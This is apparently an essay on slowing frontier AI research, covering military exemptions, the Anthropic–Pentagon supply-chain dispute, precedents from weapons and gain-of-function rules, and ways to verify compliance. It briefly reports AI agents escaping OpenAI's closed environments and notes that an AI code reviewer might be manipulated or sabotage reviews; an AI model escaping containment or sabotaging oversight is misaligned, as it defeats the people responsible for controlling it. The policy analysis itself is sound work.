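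A method can spread without anyone transferring a model. If a company publishes the 10% method, an air force's contractor can use it to train a targeting system without needing a licence. The AI Futures Project plans to make companies publish the work they do on their safety compute, which would make such methods available to every armed force in the world.

Armed forces also need several of the properties that safety researchers try to produce. An officer wants a model to be reliable, follow instructions, and ignore a false order that an enemy has hidden in a captured document. Research on truthfulness, obedience and resistance to jailbreaks helps with all three. But safety training also teaches a model to decline some requests, while a military customer may want it to carry out every lawful one.

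In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that fully autonomous weapons respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch. He would also ban their use inside the United States. Building a weapon that recognises legitimate authority would take a good deal of safety research, and an exemption for safety research would presumably cover that work.

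### Finding flaws to repair them and to attack

Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw in a program and showing that it is real, usually by making the program do something its designers didn't intend. Their work differs only after that, when the defender writes a fix and waits for people to install it, while the attacker looks for machines without it. A test of whether a model can find flaws therefore measures how useful it is to both.

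American officials treat the ability to find and patch vulnerabilities as a military matter. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at both tasks, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). OpenAI's models used the skill offensively that year in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and defensively in the attacks that OpenAI ordered on its own research systems during its autumn pause. The latter attacks were defensive because OpenAI owned the systems and repaired them.

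Better tools for finding software flaws can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a defender and an attacker have equally good models that each independently find a share p of them. If the defender repairs everything it finds before the attacker strikes, the attacker can use 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws, which is 16 when p is 0.2, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.9. If the defender gets the better model early and finds half the flaws while the attacker still finds a fifth, the attacker can use only 10.

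These numbers are only illustrative, because real defenders take time to install repairs and copies of one model would tend to find the same flaws. They do show why a regulator can't simply classify this research as defensive, and they support giving defenders a new model before the public gets it. In this simple case, a pacing rule that held both sides at 0.5 would keep them at the worst point.

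### Limits that companies wrote and then relaxed

OpenAI gave defensive work of this kind as its reason for relaxing its ban on military use. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited both weapons development and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed the second prohibition. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this.

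The new policy still forbade customers to use the service to develop or use weapons, but its restrictions now depended on what customers did rather than who they were. That is a sensible change for a company that wants to help protect hospitals and power stations, but many uses fall between that kind of protection and weapons. The Decoder reports that the spokesperson would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others ruled out military use in general.

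Meta changed its terms in November 2024, days after the report on ChatBIT, to let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama. Until then, American contractors who obeyed the licence could not use the model, though Chinese military researchers had used it anyway.

Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on it, including for national security. The change removed a limit on what Google might build or sell later, though it did not itself turn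 any particular system into a weapon.

By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon was buying directly from the frontier companies. It signed agreements with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for national security work. The companies supplied their general-purpose models or versions of them, so the Pentagon benefited from research that commercial customers and investors had largely paid for. The companies' usage rules still applied, and Anthropic's led to a lawsuit.

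### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. Claude was already running in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says American forces had reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

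| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rejects a request from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to drop the two limits |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| 27 August | A federal court in California rules against one of the designations and blocks it permanently |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
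| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to hear the case again |
| 18 November | The Trump administration asks the court to refuse |

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using a company's products on Pentagon work. A California judge called Anthropic's designation under one law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but appeals judges in Washington found "ample support" for its designation under another (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law in the California case is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might interfere with a product (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The dissenting judge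 in Washington thought that the second law required malicious intent too.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* stresses that, despite the California ruling, contractors still have to comply with the designation the Washington court upheld. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the administration's argument that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, since it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

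Michael said that day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two limits CNBC reported. The two sides evidently disagree about how much the company refused, as well as whether it may refuse. CNBC also reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so the military seems to have found them hard to give up.

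The Washington ruling matters to people who work on AI safety because the majority held, according to Mondaq, that the way Anthropic trains Claude could in itself constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused some questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating mid-operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

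An army can reasonably decline to depend on a tool that might refuse an order, but the designation also keeps the product out of other companies' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. If the ruling stands, a company takes a legal risk when it trains a model to refuse certain requests, and a pacing rule that required such training would conflict with what the Pentagon wants to buy.

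### Bans on military use and the pace of research

None of these limits on use slowed AI research. OpenAI released GPT-4 while it still banned military use, and Google developed its first Gemini models under its weapons pledge. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in 2026 and continued to release stronger models.

A ban could slow research indirectly if it cost a company enough money. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract.

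Even a complete ban on military AI would leave the 10% method legal in every laboratory. There are other good reasons to restrict military use, such as keeping people responsible for decisions to kill. But slowing progress requires a rule about research or compute, and that rule must either cover military projects or exempt them.

### A rule that covers only civilian work

Suppose a government limits capabilities research to 5% of a company's compute but exempts defence. A company with chips equal to 1 million H100s may use 50,000 of them for such research. If it agrees with the defence ministry to put another 100,000 into a military research programme, it triples its research compute without breaking the rule. Engineers who find the 10% method in the military programme will still know it when they return to commercial work. Secrecy law might forbid them to use it there, but an outside evaluator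 without a security clearance couldn't check whether they did.

The stricter the rule, the more a defence contract is worth to a company. At a limit of 50%, the same 100,000 chips would increase its research compute by only a fifth. The government would be tempted too, because it could move research into a defence programme and keep advancing while telling other countries that its companies had slowed down. A civilian-only rule would give both companies and the government a reason to create a military project even if none existed.

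The European Union's AI Act draws this line more narrowly. Its Article 2(3), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the legal grounds, including the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states. International law governs military activity separately.

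Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a chatbot to banks can't take the whole product outside the Act by also selling it to armies. If someone later uses a military system for civilian purposes, the Act applies to that use. The boundary is still hard to apply, partly because the exclusion covers national security but not ordinary public security, such as policing. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says the two are hard to tell apart in practice and predicts legal uncertainty.

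The exclusion would work badly in a pacing rule. The Act regulates products, which usually have an identifiable use when they are sold, whereas the 10% method has no particular use when engineers discover it. If they discovered it in an exclusively military project, the research would be exempt. The Act can bring a system back under the law when its use changes, but that would not help because the company would already know the method. Some weapons treaties also classify work by its purpose, but a pacing rule would have to be applied before anyone knows what the purpose will be.

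A related problem is that a company could train a large model only for a defence ministry, then use what it learned to build a civilian model. The rule would apply only to the civilian model, so the company would have done its riskiest experiments on the military one, with no requirement to make a safety case or to pause.

### Access to military sites

The alternative is to apply the same limits to everyone, which requires some way to look inside military facilities. The chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty applies regardless of who owns the chips. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Some military and intelligence data centres may exceed the limit even though they do no AI-related work.

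Article VII therefore allows different treatment for sensitive sites. They might have more automatic monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and tighter security during visits. The owners would still have to show that nobody was using the chips for dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see the arrangement as unfair. A country with many military data centres would get the lighter treatment more often, and could extend it to its commercial data centres by calling them military.

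This concession applies to monitoring how a site uses its chips. Article IV, which covers training, has no similar concession, so a military training run above 10^22 FLOP would need the same on-site approval from American and Chinese inspectors as a commercial one. According to the notes, some of the training data is expected to be classified, and the draft forbids inspectors to remove any of it. Each country's inspectors would still have to examine the code for the other's military models, which neither government is likely to accept.

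A government that signed the treaty could avoid these inspections by keeping its military training below 10^22 FLOP. That limit would allow projects like ChatBIT, which probably used a tiny fraction of that amount, but not the training of a new frontier model. The draft works fairly well in this respect. It doesn't try to prevent military use of existing models, and it allows application-specific research with no exception for weapons. Developing a drone's targeting system would be legal as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

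Secret projects are a harder case. Scher and colleagues want strong protection for whistleblowers partly because states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. A country could also request an inspection of a suspected site, but the United States and China could each use their Executive Council veto to block inspections of their own bases. A veto would arouse suspicion but give the other side no evidence.

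A domestic rule would be easier to apply to military work, because a government can give its own auditors security clearances. The auditors could count the chips in a classified programme and report only whether the total was within the limit. But they would work for the same government that wanted the capability, and neither the public nor rival companies could check their findings. Amodei's embedded evaluators would face the same problem whenever part of a company's work became secret.

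### Whether defence should be exempt

Amodei's essay contains the strongest reasons for exempting defence from pacing, though he doesn't ask for an exemption. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to each of military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind in AI might fight like medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines. He wants democracies to share AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and secure computing for classified work, and he thinks there is a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against an invader.

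If he is right about the stakes, a government that slowed its defence research while a rival continued could lose a war because of it. Software flaws give a more immediate reason not to slow down, since a country would be easier to attack if its defenders had to use older models than its attackers. Both arguments are strong when the rival hasn't agreed to slow down, but much weaker when an agreement binds both sides and each can verify that the other is complying.

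The main reply is that his example uses one general model for everything. The same geniuses who design drones could do science or build the next model. If the best way for an army to get a better drone is to develop a more capable general model, its defence programme will be a frontier AI programme, and exempting it would exempt the research that the pacing rule is meant to slow.

Military ownership doesn't make such a model easier to control either. Weaknesses in the containment and in the agents' own training let them escape OpenAI's closed environments, and a defence laboratory would use much the same technology. The laboratory might have better physical security and stricter discipline, but it would also be more secretive, so fewer outsiders would learn about an accident, and it might connect the model to weapons. The danger of losing control is a reason for the rule to cover military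 projects first, since people have the least chance to correct mistakes there.

A government could instead exempt military use but not development. Armed forces could run any model that civilians may run, train it further within the same compute limits, and receive new models early to find and repair flaws in their own systems. They couldn't train a stronger general model than anyone else could. Auditors would mostly count chips and training compute, and wouldn't have to judge what a weapon was for.

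Such an exemption would give soldiers most of what the Pentagon bought in 2025. It would protect a country against rivals who obeyed the same limits, but not against one that secretly trained a better model on a military base. A government that feared this would probably insist on a broader exemption, or on access to the rival's bases, which would mean giving the rival access to its own.

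## Where earlier rules on dual-use research drew the line

A laboratory needs live anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and it would need the same bacteria to make a weapon. The governments that banned biological weapons therefore distinguished peaceful from military work by its purpose. Other rules on dual-use research have relied on lists of substances, a measurable size, what instruments can detect, or the subject of the research.

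### Purpose and lists

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. *Biological Weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament centre UNRCPD, quotes its central promise, in which countries undertake never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in kinds and amounts with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording doesn't go out of date, because it covers any germ that biologists may make.

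The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test depends on intentions, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the real cause until 1992. Much of the programme's work had a plausible peaceful explanation, so the purpose test gave outsiders little to check. Even inspectors might have missed some of it, because vaccine plants and weapons plants use similar equipment.

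The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 keeps a purpose test but adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with quantities that inspectors can check against a site's stocks. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and plants must declare it above one tonne a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk to make plastics, and plants must declare them above 30 tonnes a year.

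The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, can lag behind the development of new weapons. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok nerve agents by the end of the Cold War, but the convention's members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the convention's purpose test, which covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but before 2019 most of these agents were not on any schedule that required countries to declare them. Inspectors use the schedules to know what to look for, and the purpose test covers chemicals they omit.

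### Detectability and size

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left underground tests legal, largely because a small one can look like an earthquake from a distance. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The three countries kept to the ban, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop weapons development. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and conducted most of their tests after 1963. A cap on large training runs could similarly push AI companies towards small experiments.

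The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a specific number, but each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves. Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5. An error that size could make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 380 kilotons.

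In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The two countries measured each other's explosions at close range in 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after they signed it. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. The limit was workable because explosions produce measurable seismic waves and only two countries had to comply, but only once both sides trusted the measurement.

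### Secret subjects and exported code

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, restricts information by subject. All information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists unless the government releases it. This applies even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any secret document. Officials don't have to judge the person's purpose or how large an advance the idea is.

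In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No appeals court ruled on whether the secrecy law could bind Morland. The law has worked better inside weapons laboratories, whose staff hold security clearances and can lose them. Nuclear weapons also require scarce materials, so someone who learns how a bomb works still can't build one without them.

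American controls on cryptography lacked that protection, because anyone with a computer could use a leaked program immediately. Until 1996 the government treated strong encryption as a munition, and in practice companies could freely export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. Every doubling in computer speed halved the time an attacker needed, so the fixed limit had become a danger to the customers who depended on it.

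The line was also hard to defend in court. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book of encryption code but refused to let him export a disk containing the same code. In another case, a federal judge held in 1996 that source code was protected speech. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could supply it. President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in November 1996, and the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

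### The Asilomar guidelines

In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical containment and weakened host organisms, and biologists would still postpone the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into official guidelines in 1976. An advisory committee ruled on new cases. NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

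Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for people who want scientists to design their own pause, but the conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on NIH money, and no industry yet stood to lose income. The precautions also let most of the research continue. The episode doesn't show whether biologists would have accepted a long halt, or whether the danger was ever large.

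### The pause on gain-of-function research

A later American pause came closer to what a pacing rule would have to do, because it stopped research by category. In genetics, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. In late 2011 reviewers examined two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine flu researchers then agreed to a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but they led the government to order its own pause.

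On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause more disease or spread more easily "in mammals via the respiratory route". Researchers could still test natural viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance them. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The government planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year.

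Officials still had to interpret the definition. In a list of answers the next month, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the definition didn't cover computer models or experiments on isolated genes, and that funding agencies would decide unclear cases one by one. Ongoing work under government contracts had stopped, but the pause was voluntary for ongoing work under grants. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) also allowed officials to steer a project towards experiments outside the definition.

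NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that 21 had been paused and that ten of those eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reports that NIH granted seven exemptions within about two months, for five MERS studies and two flu studies, and had not yet refused a request.

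The MERS researchers were trying to make the virus infect mice more severely so they could test vaccines and drugs. Mice are mammals, so the definition covered the work. GBH's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that the researchers considered their changes unlikely to make the virus worse for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed that the MERS work should resume. An exemption rate of nearly half could mean that the category was too broad or that exemptions were too easy to get. The first explanation seems more likely for the MERS studies. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu studies, didn't request an exemption. He asked the government for a better definition and predicted that any calculation of risks and benefits would still depend on somebody's judgement.

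Some of the research the pause allowed helped prepare for research it didn't allow. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other bird flu study, describes work that identified, without using live virus, changes that help bird flu proteins function in mammalian cells. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing those changes in the virus itself. This resembles the overhang that critics of an AI pause expect, though each test would now need approval if it met the new definition.

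NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months.

### How the line moved afterwards

The pause was replaced by a framework under which projects were judged by their expected result instead of the starting virus. The idea came from the government's biosecurity advisers, whose draft, NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. Under the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed any project reasonably anticipated to enhance a pathogen into one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Epstein calls this shift from lists to risk a significant advance. Some researchers objected that nobody can know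 an altered pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to apply before the result is known.

A project also had to satisfy eight criteria. One was that the new pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, whether or not it could evolve naturally. Another was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, told CIDRAP that researchers could always meet the requirement about safer methods by asking a question that only the dangerous experiment would answer. Safety researchers who wanted an exemption to use a frontier model could likewise choose a question that only such a model would answer.

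The framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development, even if the work produced an enhanced pathogen. The advisers had meant these only as examples of work that would usually be harmless. Inglesby objected that labeling a project as surveillance doesn't make a new strain safer.

In seven years, the health department reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the lower-risk parts of the third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in 63 of 361 responses to a survey that Epstein cites, biosafety professionals reported that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

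The definition also failed in a public dispute over work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH had helped pay for the work and had ruled that neither the pause nor the framework covered it, but it required the researchers to stop and report if a combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the responsible institute, denied it. According to Epstein, Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required the department's review. NIH maintains that the project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19.

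The government has since redrawn the line twice. The table combines the accounts of Epstein and of Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*:

| Rule | Agents covered | Expected effect that brought a project under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 listed germs and toxins | Any of seven, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | More disease or easier spread in mammals, through the airways |
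| 2017 framework | Any pathogen | A result likely to spread uncontrollably and be highly virulent in people |
| 2024 policy | More than 100 listed agents, plus any pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Any of nine for the listed agents, or greater pandemic potential |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any of the seven from 2012, if the consequences for society could be significant |

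The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready. The order covers research that may "seek or achieve" one of the seven effects, so it can apply to a team that didn't intend any of them. An institution that violates it can lose its current federal funding and be barred from life-science grants for up to five years.

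This definition is broad, and its limit, "significant societal consequences", is vague. Godbold and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that NIH officials and the researchers they fund had reportedly struggled to apply the criteria consistently. They think scientists are probably holding back important proposals as a result. The term "gain of function" is also a poor guide to which papers are relevant. Of about 20,100 papers that mention it in the title or abstract, only 145, or 0.7%, seemed to concern dangerous work. Of 62 papers in which researchers gave one microbe a disease-related gene from another, only a dozen used the term. A search for papers labelled "capabilities research" could likewise return irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones.

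### Features that AI research shares or lacks

Frontier training has a physical signature, as a large nuclear test does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chips come from a narrow supply chain. A FLOP ceiling would then work somewhat like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and it would need an equally well-tested method of measurement. But the ceiling would limit capabilities less each year, because algorithmic progress lets a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as in 1974. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

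Better methods have no such signature. The 10% method could be a few lines of code, more like the encryption program on Karn's disk than a warhead. Few companies can train a frontier model, but thousands of people can test a small change on eight chips. They could also make the discovery independently, working from public information as Morland did. Commercial demand is at least as strong as it was for encryption, and AI already has an industry, which molecular biology lacked in 1975.

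The gain-of-function pause also worked because the American government could stop virologists by withholding their grants. It mostly lacks that leverage over frontier AI research, which customers and investors pay for. Epstein points out that extending the biological rules to private work would require new regulations or a new law, and Trump's order only asked officials for a strategy and, where necessary, proposed legislation. A pacing rule for AI would face the same lack of authority over private work from the start.

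A shared purpose made some of the biological rules easier to accept. Most virologists and their critics wanted to prevent pandemics but disagreed about which experiments would help. AI researchers share no such aim. As the July 2026 letter showed, they have something like the Asilomar scientists' willingness to raise the alarm, but their employers compete much harder than university laboratories did.

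A body that rules on new cases kept the Asilomar guidelines up to date, and AI research could have a similar body. But under a research rule like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, it would receive far more requests than the health department, which reviewed only four projects in seven years. Its rulings would also be harder to make, because natural epidemics give virologists some idea of what makes a pathogen dangerous, while AI developers have no comparable record of which abilities lead to disaster.

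The chemical treaty's combination may be the most useful to copy. A pacing rule could set thresholds for training compute, list the techniques that need permission, and add a general clause for anything the list omits. Companies would know in advance what most of their engineers were allowed to do, and the body that issues rulings could focus on new kinds of work. Someone would still need to enforce the general clause, and small experiments would remain as hard to detect as small underground explosions were in 1963.

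## How a slowdown could be verified and enforced

Inspectors checking an AI slowdown would have to examine declared companies, account for declared chips, and find undeclared projects. Declared companies and data centres can cooperate with inspectors to prove that they obey the rule, but inspectors would have to find undeclared projects without help from the people running them.

Scher's June 2026 catalogue of ways to verify a ban on AI research covers these three tasks and adds a fourth, which is to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading:

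| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI-assisted code review, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what chips are doing |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protection of models that can do AI research |

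Scher doesn't count five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last row, as verification in the usual sense, but they would still give other countries some assurance. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Finding undeclared projects

Whistleblowers top Scher's list of ways to expose secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding them. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, protects them from retaliation and lets them stay anonymous, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On the same terms, a $1 billion fine under a pacing law would earn an informant $100 million to $300 million. A secret government project would probably never be fined, so asylum for the informant and their family, which Scher also suggests,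 might matter more in that case.

Governments could set up such a programme without any new technology. It could also expose small steps that leave no other evidence, because an engineer can describe the 10% method and say who is using it. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each has a 2% chance of reporting each year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% for a project of 100 people but only 10% for a team of five. The engineer must also realise that the method is illegal, which is unlikely under a rule that bans only "dramatic" savings in compute.

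Intelligence agencies would have less to look for than in a nuclear weapons programme, because small experiments need so few chips that they leave little trace. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying a research ban.

If other evidence raised suspicion, inspectors could visit under a rule like one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections of any site in a member country at short notice and doesn't let the country refuse. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a determined government.

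### Checking declared companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would place similar auditors in high-risk AI companies. The verification authority would supply them so that companies couldn't choose their own. Governments could start this quickly if companies let the auditors in. Auditors who attended meetings and read experiment records might notice that a dozen teams had each found a small improvement and that the company was combining them. But they couldn't read everything at a company where AI systems write most of the code.

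Scher gives AI-assisted code review an even higher priority. An AI system would screen all of a company's research and production code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, for possible violations. Inspectors might learn that a file contains a new training algorithm without seeing the algorithm, which would protect the company's secrets.

Companies already use AI tools to review code for bugs, but using them to enforce a treaty would take more development. Inspectors would need proof that every required review takes place. They would also need to know that the reviewing model is competent, resists manipulation and isn't trying to sabotage the review.

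A working system could flag the 10% method on the day an engineer wrote it. A long series of small steps would also give it many chances to detect a violation. Even if it caught only one violation in ten, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one in a chain of 44 (1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99), assuming its misses are independent. They may not be, because a system that fails to recognise one kind of method may miss every example of it.

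False alarms would be a more routine problem. If engineers made 10,000 code changes a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would send inspectors about 100 harmless cases daily. The system also needs a clear rule to apply. It may detect that a method is new, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether new methods are allowed.

Inspectors without access to a company's code could test its finished models for unexplained gains in capability. These tests would detect the combined effect of many small improvements. Scher regards such a gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

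### Checking declared chips

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start locating chips immediately if governments let them into data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Later, a chip could confirm its own location by exchanging timed signals with servers in known places, but manufacturers would probably first have to make chips harder to tamper with.

It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. Scher suggests software that classifies each job by its power draw, its memory use and the organisation running it, similar to how cloud providers detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. If a treaty banned all new training, the software would only have to distinguish training from inference. But most rules would allow some training, and a permitted run may look similar from outside whether or not it uses the 10% method. This monitoring needs considerable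 research before inspectors could rely on it.

Scher and Thiergart also describe how records of computing jobs could be used to rule out large training runs. The owner of a data centre records every job, and inspectors re-run some of the jobs in another data centre that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

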